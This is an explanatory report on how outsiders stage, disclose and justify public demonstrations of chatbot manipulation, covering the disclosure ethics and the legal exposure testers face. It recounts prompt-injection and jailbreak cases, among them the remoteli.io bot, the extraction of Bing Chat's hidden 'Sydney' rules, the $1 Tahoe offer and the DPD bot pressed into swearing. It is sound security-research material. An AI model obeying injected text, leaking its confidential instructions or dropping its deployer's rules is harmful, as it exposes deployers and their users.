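# Public demonstrations of chatbot manipulation: how outsiders stage them, disclose them and justify them

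## What public demonstrations of chatbot manipulation are

In a public demonstration of chatbot manipulation, an outside tester gets a chatbot in ordinary public use to behave in a way that the companies that built and run it did not intend. The tester works for neither company and publishes the result to show that the weakness exists. The result can be published as a screenshot on social media, a newspaper column or a research paper.

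The practice took shape in 2022 and 2023, as companies began to build products on large language models, programs that generate text by continuing the text they receive. A forerunner was Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and quickly withdrew after it began posting racist and sexist messages in response to users' questions (Fortune, 2023). Outsiders had probed ordinary software for decades, but that mostly required technical skill, and manipulating a chatbot takes much less. In Gizmodo's *Users Exploit a Twitter Remote Work Bot to Claim Responsibility* (2022), the British computer scientist Simon Willison said that an attacker doesn't need to be a programmer, only to be able to type in plain English.

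### How a deployed chatbot is put together

The customer-service chatbot on a shop's website looks like a single program. It is usually an assembly of parts from more than one company.

A chatbot's developer is the company that makes the underlying model, and its deployer is the company that puts the model into its own product. OpenAI is both when it offers ChatGPT. The roles were largely split for the chat feature that Microsoft launched in its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Microsoft's help page lists OpenAI's GPT-4 among the technologies behind that feature. When somebody finds a weakness, the deployer can rewrite the chatbot's instructions or switch it off, but only the developer can retrain the model.

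Developers train their models to decline certain requests. Kumari wrote in *Explained* in November 2026 that this creates a tension, because the same model must also be helpful and follow instructions, and that safety training cannot cover every way of framing a request.

The deployer then adds its own instructions, which the user does not normally see. They give the chatbot a name, a tone and a list of things to avoid. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, showed that applications built on GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, joined the deployer's instructions and the user's text into one continuous passage, with no reliable boundary between them. One variant of GPT-3 accepted instructions and input separately, but Willison noted that text in the input could still override the instructions.

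Many chatbots can also search the web, read files or use other software. Microsoft (2023) said that the new Bing based its answers on high-ranking web content and linked to the pages it had used. A company may also give a chatbot access to customer records or let it act on a user's behalf.

The last part is the safety classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that its classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreaks in its own test from 86 to 4.4 percent, according to Kumari. About 440 attempts still worked.

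When a chatbot declines a request, an outside tester often cannot tell whether a classifier blocked the input, the model itself declined or the user interface cut the answer short. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the obstacles to rigorous work on commercial systems. The same problem arises when an attack succeeds, because a screenshot shows that some part of the system failed but seldom shows which.

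### Where manipulation enters

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safety training, and its classifier if it has one, so that it produces what these safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks present a forbidden request as fiction or role-play, and others start with innocent questions and gradually approach the forbidden subject. Most elicit only one or a few answers. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that elicits a whole class of harmful behaviors, so developers have more reason to worry about it.

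How much a jailbreak matters depends on its capability gain, or uplift, which is what it lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. A jailbreak that produces a rude poem provides no uplift, but one that produces working help with a cyberattack might provide a lot. The size of the gain can be hard to establish, as it was in the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

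Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction although its operator did not intend it to. It works because nothing separates instructions from other text in what the model reads. In a direct injection the user types the text into the conversation, while in an indirect one the model reads it in a web page, email or file while doing something else. The victim of an indirect injection may therefore be a user who typed nothing unusual. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which a website pastes a visitor's entry into a database command and the database executes part of the entry as code. Programmers largely solved that problem by passing commands and data separately. In September 2022 Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note to his post calling one extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current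 architecture.

Planted content is false material that someone puts on the web so that a chatbot with search repeats it as fact. It requires no hidden instructions and breaks no safeguards. The chatbot is designed to summarize web pages, and it fails by relying on an unreliable page. The best-known example is a journalist's made-up article about hot dogs.

These categories overlap in practice. A message that gets a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules is a prompt injection, and it is also a jailbreak if one of those rules was a safeguard.

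### Testers and disclosure

Companies also attack their own systems. In computer security, a red team was originally a group authorized to imitate an adversary's attack on an organization. AI researchers use the term more loosely, and Longpre and colleagues apply it to outsiders who may have no one's consent. In this report, a contracted red team works under contract with the developer or deployer, and a third-party tester has no contract with either. The contracted team has permission and usually better access, but the company can control what it publishes. The third-party tester is free to publish but may lose an account or be sued for it. Some researchers therefore want companies to offer a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban testers who follow stated rules.

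A tester who finds a weakness must decide whom to tell first. Coordinated disclosure means reporting the weakness privately to the company and publishing only after the company fixes it or an agreed date passes. The period in between, called the embargo, gives the company time to act before attackers can read about the weakness.

Full disclosure means publishing the details of a weakness immediately, without waiting for a repair. This alerts both users and people who would exploit the weakness.

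Prompt injection was both demonstrated publicly and reported privately. In September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted examples on Twitter of GPT-3 abandoning a translation task to follow instructions in the text it was supposed to translate. Later that month Jon Cefalu of the security firm Preamble commented on the blog of Schneier (2022), a well-known security writer. Cefalu wrote that he had discovered the issue on May 3 and reported it privately the same day, and that he was now releasing his report because of the news coverage and because attackers had begun to use the method. His claim to priority rests on his own account. If that account is accurate, he kept the issue from the public for more than four months and disclosed it because others had found it too.

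Testers had no settled custom for disclosing their findings. In informal discussions with others in the field, Longpre and colleagues found that views varied widely on whether and when to notify a company, and on whether to release prompts at all.

### Four early cases

Goodside's examples ran in a test environment, but a live target appeared within days. By Willison's account, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot called remoteli.io on September 15, 2022. The bot used GPT-3 to answer any tweet mentioning remote work and was supposed to be cheerful about the subject. Twitter users found that if they put new instructions in their tweets, the bot would carry them out in public, under the startup's name.

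Twitter users made a remote-work bot accept responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster, draw pictures out of text characters and call members of Congress serial killers, The Decoder (2022) reported. When a user asked it to threaten the president, it replied, "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work." The bot also revealed its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work and to speak as "we". Much of this was a prank, although The Decoder noted that some of the output broke Twitter's rules. Gizmodo asked OpenAI for comment and received no immediate answer, and its article includes no statement from the startup behind the bot.

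Bing Chat was a much larger target. Microsoft opened it to its first users in February 2023, and on February 9 Kevin Liu, a computer science student at Stanford, used a direct prompt injection to obtain what he took to be its hidden instructions and posted them. According to Neowin (2023), the chatbot first replied that it could not ignore its instructions, then printed their opening anyway, including the words "Consider Bing Chat whose code name is Sydney." One rule in the text prohibited the chatbot from disclosing the name Sydney. Another, in extracts Willison (2023) published that day, described the rules as "confidential and permanent".

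Liu's screenshots did not prove that the instructions were real, because language models can invent plausible text. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* (2023) warned that all of it might be invented or out of date. As evidence that the instructions were real, Liu noted that the chatbot kept reciting similar text. BGR reported that Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, then confirmed that the rules were genuine and called them "part of an evolving list of controls". She explained that Sydney was an internal code name for an earlier chat project. By the time TechRadar published *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*, the original commands no longer worked, but this is only weak evidence that Microsoft had also blocked other ways of extracting the instructions.

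In December 2023 attention moved from technology companies to a car dealer, Chevrolet of Watsonville in California, whose website had a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* traced the chatbot to Fullpath, a firm that sells marketing software to dealerships. General Motors contacted the magazine to stress that individual dealers had signed up for the tool themselves.

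Chris White, a software engineer, started the episode by getting the bot to write code for equations of fluid flow and posting the result on the social network Mastodon. Others joined in, including Chris Bakke, a developer, who instructed the bot to end every answer with a phrase declaring it a legally binding offer. He then offered to buy a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for one dollar. Landymore reported for Futurism that the bot replied "That's a deal, and that's a legally binding offer" and added "no takesies backsies". VentureBeat put the car's normal starting price at $58,195.

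The exchange showed that a customer could overwrite the deployer's instructions. The bot "agreed" only by repeating words Bakke had dictated, and its reply did not show that the dealer owed anyone a car.

The chatbot disappeared from the Watsonville site, and other dealerships began to disable theirs. About a day after the first posts, The Autopian tried Fullpath's chatbots on other dealers' sites and reported that it could not reproduce the results because they rejected every question that was not about cars. Fullpath's chief executive, Horwitz, was unapologetic. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Horwitz (2023) wrote that users had made 3,000 attempts to get silly answers and that 99 percent had failed, and he announced new measures against such attempts. The figures come from the vendor, which did not define failure. One success was enough to make the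 news, and even at face value the figures imply about 30 over a weekend.

The last of the four began as a complaint in January 2024, when Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician in London, was trying to find a parcel. The delivery company DPD's chatbot could neither help him nor connect him to a person, so he asked it for a joke, then for a poem about its own failings. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) recounted in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* that the chatbot complied and described DPD as "the worst delivery firm in the world". It first replied that it was not allowed to swear, but swore when Beauchamp pressed it. He posted the conversation on X on January 18.

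DPD disabled the part of the chatbot responsible. In a statement carried by the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, DPD said it had used AI in its chat successfully for years and that an error had occurred after a system update the day before. The explanation is plausible, but nobody outside DPD could check it. The chatbot seemed to be online again by Monday, January 22. Beauchamp wrote that he was no closer to finding his parcel.

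Reports of these four cases mention no private warning to the companies before the posts went up, so each counts as full disclosure.

### Who stages demonstrations, and what they try to prove

Most of the people in these cases were hobbyists or irritated customers who acted out of curiosity and amusement, for an audience of other users. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-criminals “Jailbreak” AI Chatbots For Malicious Ends* described online communities where hobbyists trade jailbreaking tactics, and quoted a threat researcher who saw exploration as their main motive. The article also relayed a warning from SlashNext, a security company, that criminals were selling tools that mostly just connect to jailbroken public chatbots, which would mean that the kind of jailbreaks hobbyists share for fun are also being sold.

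Academics work more systematically. They test a technique many times, often on several models, and publish their method along with the results. Longpre and colleagues credit outside researchers with finding, among other things, that safeguards were weaker in languages with little training data and that ordinary persuasion techniques worked on models. These researchers prefer to test systems with millions of users because the risk is immediate, even though those systems give them the least access to the model's workings.

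Security firms have the skills to stage these demonstrations and a commercial interest in doing so, because a firm that sells protection gains when the danger looks large. When Preamble released its report on prompt injection, it chose a title that offered a start on solving the problem as well as a description of it. Preamble's commercial interest does not make its finding wrong.

Journalists bring chatbot behavior to a wide audience, even when the behavior isn't new. In February 2023, Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* published a long and unsettling conversation with Bing Chat. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose he was glad it was happening in the open, since such things were "impossible to discover in the lab". Fortune found that an earlier version had apparently treated a user in India in much the same way months before.

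Rival companies may also stage demonstrations, and they have the most obvious motive to exaggerate. The Watsonville episode illustrates how a competitor could benefit, though nobody has shown that one was behind it. According to Horwitz, users got the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to recommend a Tesla, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, commented on the episode.

A demonstration can support either of two claims, which need different evidence. One is that a specific product is weak, which a single authentic transcript can establish. The DPD case showed only that one company's chatbot ignored that company's rules on one day. The Watsonville case spread to other dealerships, but it still concerned chatbots from the same vendor.

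The other claim is that a whole class of systems shares the weakness. To support it, a tester must show that the same method works on products from different deployers, or explain why it should. Testers had done both for prompt injection by February 2023. It had worked on Goodside's translation examples, the remote-work bot, the assistant in the note-taking program Notion and Bing Chat, and Willison had traced the shared weakness to the way applications combine trusted and untrusted text. A deployer can answer the narrower claim by changing the chatbot's instructions or switching it off, as DPD and the car dealers did, but neither step fixes other companies' chatbots.

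## Deciding whether a public demonstration is justified

Someone who thinks they have found a way to manipulate a chatbot can tell the developer or deployer privately, run a controlled experiment on their own copy, or manipulate the real product and show the public what happened. The copy can be either a model that anyone can download or a test chatbot built on the same commercial model as the product.

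An experiment on a copy of a chatbot puts no customer at risk, and it can reveal a weakness that a whole class of systems shares. Goodside's first examples of prompt injection ran in a test environment, and they were enough to start the discussion. But testing a copy cannot prove that a particular shop's chatbot is weak, because an outsider does not know the shop's instructions or whether the shop also uses a classifier.

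Whether to report a weakness privately or demonstrate it publicly depends partly on whether anyone can fix it. Carlini (2024), who spent years breaking websites and machine-learning systems, explains his rule in *Why I attack*. If the people who run a system can fix it, and the fix stops further abuse, he gives them time before he publishes. If no fix would help, he publishes immediately, because delay only lets more people rely on something broken.

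When he found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, he gave OpenAI 90 days to fix it before he disclosed it. He disclosed an attack on Glaze, a tool that alters artists' images to make them useless for training AI, without waiting. Artists cannot recall images they have already posted, so each day of silence could lead more of them to trust a protection that did not work. But as a student at Berkeley, he kept quiet for four years about a flaw that let him change other students' enrollment, because the people who had built the system were gone and students had no choice but to use it.

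This rule is hard to apply to chatbots, because a deployer can repair one product while the general weakness remains. Carlini's case for speed also depends on people being able to protect themselves once they know about a flaw, so publicity is easiest to justify when the people at risk can act on it. For example, users who learn that an assistant obeys instructions hidden in emails can disconnect it from their mailboxes. But they can do very little about a jailbreak that gets a model to help with cyberattacks, while an attacker can use the news at once.

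### The case for publicity

Advocates of publicity argue first that users bear a risk they cannot judge. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States, using scenarios about a fictional chatbot. Participants widely recognized failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that begin earlier, in how developers collect data or decide to release a product. The survey did not treat weakness to adversarial prompting as a separate category, so it is only indirect evidence that users misjudge the risk of manipulation.

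But knowing about a danger doesn't always help. SecurityWeek noted that staged attacks on insulin pumps and cars had caught the public's attention, but that the people who defend companies often struggle to turn awareness into action. Chatbot users can, for example, check an answer elsewhere or keep confidential files out of the conversation, but a screenshot of a chatbot swearing gives them little reason to do either.

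Advocates also argue that companies ignore private reports. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) states that the research team sent a report to Anthropic in April 2026 and again on May 20, and received no meaningful feedback. The team then wrote to individual safety researchers at the company, one of whom answered and promised to pass the findings on. OpenAI received its report on May 20 and replied within days. The two companies' different responses to the same finding give outsiders a reason to try private reporting but to limit how long they wait for a reply.

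In *Jailbreaking*, Van hamme, who writes for Blue41, a security group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, argues that companies are indifferent to jailbreaks and not entirely wrong to be. He reasons that attackers take the easiest route, and they can download a capable model from which someone has already permanently removed the safeguards, whereas a jailbreak of a commercial chatbot needs constant adjustment as the defenses change. Most of what a jailbreak yields was also already available in textbooks and search engines. Van hamme calls this situation temporary because the stakes rise once models handle payments, software and email on their own.

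At least one developer now has good reason to read reports of jailbreaks. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5, its newest product, was unavailable for almost three weeks, until July 1. Anthropic also announced a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security weaknesses, to receive reports of possible cyber jailbreaks of the model. A vendor of shop chatbots has much less reason to worry if someone gets its chatbot to write a poem.

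The remaining argument for publicity is that a vivid example persuades people whom a paper does not reach. The best-known example is from 2015, when the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while a *Wired* reporter drove it along a highway at 70 miles an hour. They had told Chrysler about the weakness the previous October, and the company quietly offered a software upgrade days before the story appeared. After the video spread, Chrysler announced a recall that potentially covered 1.4 million vehicles. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Jeep hackers*, Valasek said there would have been no recall without the *Wired* article. He added that *60 Minutes* had shown a similar attack in a closed environment and nobody had cared.

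Valasek was defending his own stunt, but the order of events supports him. It also shows that the private report mattered. Miller described their practice as telling the company first, then announcing a conference talk and a news story. Chrysler knew about the flaw for months, and publicity gave it a reason to hurry. In Santa Clara University's *A Cybersecurity Ethics Case Study*, a defender of PunkSpider, a tool that scans websites for weaknesses and publishes the results, argues that companies fix published flaws fast because customers and investors can see them.

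Critics called the Jeep stunt reckless because other drivers were on the road. In a survey covered in Security Buyer's *Security flaws with life-threatening implications require alternative disclosure*, 36 percent of respondents thought researchers should demonstrate a life-threatening flaw only in private, with willing participants. Thirteen percent chose a public conference and another 13 percent a live system. These figures do not apply directly to chatbots, since few chatbots can kill anyone, but even a harmless stunt burdens people who never agreed to take part.

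### The case against publicity

The most immediate risk of a public demonstration is that others will copy it. A screenshot usually shows the method as well as the result, because the method is whatever the user typed. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) describes this happening at Chevrolet of Watsonville. Somebody copied Chris White's screenshots to X hours after his first post, and many people then tried their own versions on the chatbot.

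A common defense of publishing manipulation methods is that attackers already know them. *Blind Compliance* (2026) names a jailbreak and its creator, who takes public credit for it. The researchers reasoned that jailbreaks circulate freely in jailbreaking communities but get little study elsewhere, so publication would probably help security researchers more than attackers. That argument is fair for an academic paper but weaker for a viral post, which reaches many people who have never visited those communities. How many real attackers use published methods is an empirical question.

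Publicity can also hurt a deployer that built neither the model nor the chatbot. When Business Insider called the Watsonville dealership, a salesperson had heard of strange activity on the website but knew little more. The chatbot was Fullpath's product, but the screenshots carried the dealership's name. Fullpath's chief executive, Horwitz, estimated that several hundred dealers used the same product. The dealer may be responsible for choosing to offer the chatbot to customers, but a tester who named only the vendor would have spared a small business some ridicule and warned more of the people concerned.

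A false alarm can do far more damage than a prank, as the Fable 5 episode showed. Amazon's researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but an outside reviewer, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, reached a compatible judgment. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that she found the jailbreak easy to perform but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. Moussouris also joined an open letter asking the Secretary of Commerce to lift the controls, because security professionals needed the models for their work.

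Some of the harm continued after the models became available again. Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but acknowledged that it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The alarm began when the government learned of a research report, so withholding a finding from the general public does not protect against overreaction. Before telling anyone, a tester can reduce the danger by checking whether weaker, freely available models do the same thing.

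Public demonstrations also raise the suspicion that the real motive is fame. Security specialists have argued for years about "stunt hacking", which Duo Security described as hacking with dramatic elements added to make it real for an audience. Valsmith (2015), in *Lets Call Stunt Hacking What it is, Media Whoring*, complained that the public and the media get into a frenzy over technology they barely understand while the security company hopes for sales leads. Anitian objected to the Jeep episode in *Enough with the Stunt Hacking*, arguing that legitimate researchers go to peer review or to the vendor and do not bring a journalist along in the car.

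Some evidence about motives comes from *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), which reports interviews with 28 people who attacked language models, most of them prominent in online discussions of the subject. They acted mainly out of curiosity and for fun, and to some degree from concern about harm. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, when ChatGPT was new and commercial chatbot testing hardly existed. The answers may also understate the desire for attention, which people seldom admit to an interviewer.

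Carlini is unusually open about his motives. He wrote that he attacks systems because he enjoys puzzles, and that other people are more driven by the wish to do good. He was answering Ben Zhao, a computer scientist whose research group made Glaze. By Carlini's account, Zhao believed that Carlini did not care about improving security. Carlini argued that people can enjoy the work and still care about its effects, and that nobody can fix a system without knowing it is broken.

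In *Utilitarian Nightmare*, the security researcher Caudill argued that only the consequences of a release count, not the motives behind it. He also warned that self-interest, bias and ego can distort a researcher's estimate of those consequences. His own example was an article explaining the mistakes in a piece of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files for money. The article could help victims recover their data, but it also showed the criminals what to fix, and he wrote that he was still not sure publishing it had been ethical. A researcher who hopes for fame therefore has good reason to ask someone with nothing to gain whether the public needs to see the finding.

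### Whether another jailbreak teaches anything

One objection from inside the field is that most jailbreaks are no longer worth publishing. Rando made this case in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, published in 2025 on the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. He wrote that early jailbreaks exposed a real vulnerability by showing that a model's trained refusals fail when somebody rewords a request. A few later papers introduced new kinds of attack, including automated ones. After that, researchers mostly competed for slightly higher success rates.

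Rando separates finding a new vulnerability from building a better attack on a known one, and sees little academic value in the latter. He notes that researchers who measure robustness still use one of the original automated attacks rather than its slightly improved successors. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, he also compares jailbreaks with buffer overflows, programming errors that let an attacker write past the memory set aside for some data. After the classic paper on these errors, the work that mattered was on new ways to exploit them and new defenses, and hundreds more examples would have added little.

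The version on ICLR Blogposts includes objections Rando had collected. One was that even minor jailbreak work trains people and builds a community that might later achieve more. Rando largely agreed, but thought the same people could often do more good on harder problems. Another was that systems are becoming more robust. He agreed that this was true in practice, but added that every system had been broken in some way and that closed commercial products make progress hard to measure.

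Rando, writing for researchers, judges a demonstration by what researchers learn from it. The Watsonville demonstration had no value by that test, since Goodside and Willison had described the same weakness 15 months earlier. But other dealers began to disable their chatbots after the posts, which suggests that they had not known of the weakness or had not thought it concerned them. A demonstration can therefore inform the people who buy and use a product even when specialists already know of the weakness.

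Nearly everything about language models is news to somebody, so a tester who relies on this defense should be able to name the audience and explain what that audience could do differently. The defense also weakens quickly with repetition. Once dealers had seen one chatbot ignore its instructions, another screenshot from the same site added very little. One of Rando's criteria, that researchers should attack systems somebody claims are robust, applies almost unchanged to public demonstrations. If a company has told its customers that its chatbot is safe, a demonstration tests a claim they rely on, so it has more value than another prank on a product that nobody claimed was safe.

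A lack of novelty is a poor reason to skip the private report. *ADVERSA* (2026) jailbroke models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the researcher notified none of the companies because the methods were already well known and exposed no new technical vulnerability. The study withheld the exact prompts, which reduced the risk of imitation. But a company may know about a technique and wrongly believe that it has blocked it, and an email correcting that belief takes almost no effort.

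### How researchers justify their attacks

Published ethics statements show which of these arguments researchers use. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviews papers describing 15 prototypes that use language models to break into computer systems. Chatbot demonstrations attack the model itself, but they raise the same question of whether to publish something that criminals could use.

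Thirteen of the 15 papers discussed ethics. The most common justification, given in 60 percent, was that the work helps defenders prepare. Twenty percent described the prototype as too unsophisticated for real use. Two papers cited evidence that attackers were already using language models, two presented their work as a continuation of existing research or tools, and two appealed to transparency. Only one mentioned an ethics board.

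The argument that defenders must prepare is plausible, but it would justify almost any attack paper unless the researchers specify which defenders they mean and what those defenders should do. Three papers gave concrete advice on detecting such attacks or repairing the weaknesses. Happe and Cito also found that some researchers described their work differently depending on the purpose. One group reported in its results that models using its tool had fully succeeded in 5 of 10 simulated networks and partially in 9, but wrote in its ethics section that the tool's limited abilities restricted the harm it could do. Happe and Cito were not neutral judges of the custom, since they favor openness and wrote three of the papers they reviewed.

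Papers about jailbreaks contain similar reasoning. In *Moral Combat* (2026), researchers accepted that malicious users might exploit their method, but believed that publication was essential because transparency raises awareness and motivates developers to build better safeguards. Researchers write ethics statements before publication, so they can only predict whether developers will respond this way, though the prediction can be checked later.

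### Who profits from the warning

The most serious conflict of interest arises when a company sells protection against the attack it demonstrates. That company decides which product to test, what counts as a success and how alarming the announcement sounds. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an article on jailbreaks that refers readers who fear an attack to its own incident response team. The same article includes the view that most AI models are safe when people operate them responsibly, so a commercial interest does not always lead to exaggeration.

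A firm's commercial interest can also affect which remedy it recommends. Van hamme played down the present danger of jailbreaks, which does not sound like a sales pitch. But he also argued that filters against prompt injection might be a flawed strategy on their own and that organizations needed a more comprehensive approach. His group specializes in risk assessment and in monitoring how models behave, and the article ends by inviting organizations to get in touch. The advice may well be right, but readers should notice when demonstrators recommend something they also offer.

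The targeted companies have interests too. Fullpath used the attention from Watsonville to advertise a free 30-day trial, in the same statement where Horwitz claimed that 99 percent of the attempts had failed. Business Insider looked at some of the chatbot's logs and confirmed that it had often rejected silly requests and insisted on talking about cars, which supports the claim that many attempts failed but not the 99 percent figure.

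Academics and hobbyists usually have less money at stake, but they can still gain reputation. Happe and Cito counted prestige among the motives of ethical hackers, whose research often goes unpaid. A firm or researcher can make a demonstration easier to trust by stating any commercial interest next to the finding, publishing how many attempts failed and how many succeeded, and letting someone with no stake repeat the test. If a security firm will do none of this, its demonstration is best treated as advertising until someone else confirms it.

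### Four questions applied to the Chevrolet chatbot

Before any test, a tester can ask what is new, who needs to know, what a private report would achieve and who gains. The Watsonville case is useful for trying out these questions because its participants acted on impulse. White was looking at cars when he noticed that the dealer's chat window ran on ChatGPT, and he asked it the least car-related question he could think of.

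The weakness was already known, but White showed that it existed in a product that ordinary car buyers were using. Chris Bakke then got the chatbot to agree to sell him a Tahoe for one dollar, which made it easy to understand why a business might care. Later screenshots were entertaining but added little else.

Dealers, especially the several hundred using Fullpath's product, needed to know that the chatbot could be manipulated, and so did other businesses about to install something similar. Shoppers needed a warning less, since no customer appears to have lost money. Business Insider also reported Horwitz as saying that the chatbot had disclosed no confidential dealership data.

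A private report to Fullpath might have achieved a lot, since the company shut down the Watsonville chatbot quickly once it noticed the traffic. But the dealership might not have known what to do with a report, and a quiet fix by Fullpath would not have warned businesses that bought chatbots from other vendors.

The people who posted gained attention and Fullpath gained publicity for its free trial, while the dealership was ridiculed. Many people who stage security demonstrations also sell a defense, which gives them a commercial conflict of interest, but none of these posters is known to have done so.

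Given these answers, one public example was justified, but the rush that followed was not. White's request was harmless, and the dealers who switched off their chatbots had learned something useful. He could have achieved most of that benefit with less harm to the dealership by reporting the problem first, then posting the exchange with the vendor named instead of the dealer.

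## Permission under law, terms of service and safe harbors

A tester with good reasons for a public demonstration may still lack permission to carry it out. Leading developers forbid users to jailbreak their models, even for research. A company that objects can close the tester's account, sue for breach of contract or bring a claim under anti-hacking laws. Some companies have promised not to take some of these steps, but each promise covers only certain tests and binds only the company that made it.

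### Bans and broken contracts

The best-documented penalty is the loss of an account. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, the chatbot company Inflection and the image-generator company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot judge how many of these bans were fair. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, one of Longpre's co-authors, without warning or explanation after he investigated how closely its images copied existing work. Midjourney gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost him hundreds of dollars, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open another account.

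A ban can disrupt a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same account, while a customer who wants one screenshot of a shop's chatbot may have no account to lose. Longpre and colleagues reported that many researchers wait for someone else to go first, or choose milder tests than the risks call for. Many also work on Meta's Llama 2, which they can download and attack on their own machines without being banned.

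Anyone who opens an account with a developer accepts its terms of service, which include a usage policy listing what users may not do with the model. Breaking the policy breaks the contract, so the company can close the account or, in principle, sue. A court would normally want to know how much money the company lost, which would be very little if the model had only written a rude poem. Midjourney was unusually blunt in its December 2023 terms, warning users who knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property at its expense that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

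Journalists have reason to worry too. After the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, the company asked the court to dismiss claims and alleged that the newspaper's research into OpenAI's model amounted to hacking.

### Laws against hacking

The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access, and also allows civil lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues thought a developer could use it against researchers who access a model in an unintended way, though they acknowledged that the legal analysis is complicated.

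In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly. It held that people exceed authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. This helps a tester who only types into a public chat window. But the Court did not decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can, so terms of service might still matter.

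The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. To qualify, a tester must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to promote security or safety. The policy guides federal prosecutors and does not stop a company from suing.

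The department's policy also fits chatbots badly. A tester who gets a shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's order has found a security flaw, but one who gets it to give racist answers may not have. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, made this point in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, saying the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department how the policy applied to AI and was still waiting for guidance in January 2026.

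The other American law is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so a developer might argue that a jailbreak circumvents such a measure. Violations can be criminal if they are willful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, which could include demonstrations that a security firm stages to attract customers.

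The Librarian of Congress can exempt classes of work from this prohibition for three years at a time. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to test the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. This included research on biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Librarian rejected the request on the recommendation of Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights. Perlmutter reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their online platforms, so an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns", as Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* quoted the rule. A company bans a researcher under its contract, and a copyright exemption would not restore the account.

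The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of trustworthiness research, welcomed the final rule even though it refused the exemption. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the council said the rule clarified that techniques used in such research do not violate Section 1201. If that reading is right, these researchers did not need the exemption. But a court might read the law differently, so an explanation attached to a refusal gives testers less certainty than an exemption would.

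The Library of Congress (2024) rule took effect on October 28, 2024. In the next round, now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office accepted petitions until August 24, 2026, and published its proposed rules that October. Exemptions from this round would start in October 2027.

Authorization also matters in Britain and the European Union. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to gain access to a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorized, and the Act as Parliament passed it has no defense for good-faith research. An EU directive of 2013 requires member states to criminalize intentional access "without right" to an information system, at least when the person breaches a security measure and the case is not minor. Each country implements the directive through its own law, so a tester's legal position can differ between member states. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency,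 published recommendations on national disclosure policies in April 2022, but these do not bind prosecutors.

### Seven developers compared

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers' public policies for their main AI systems. They recorded whether each company gave researchers special access, paid for reports of flaws or promised not to sue, and how it handled users who broke its rules. They also drew on informal discussions with colleagues, but noted that these left out everyone whom legal risk had deterred from testing at all. The researchers would themselves benefit from the protection they were asking for, but most of the comparison rests on documents that anyone could check.

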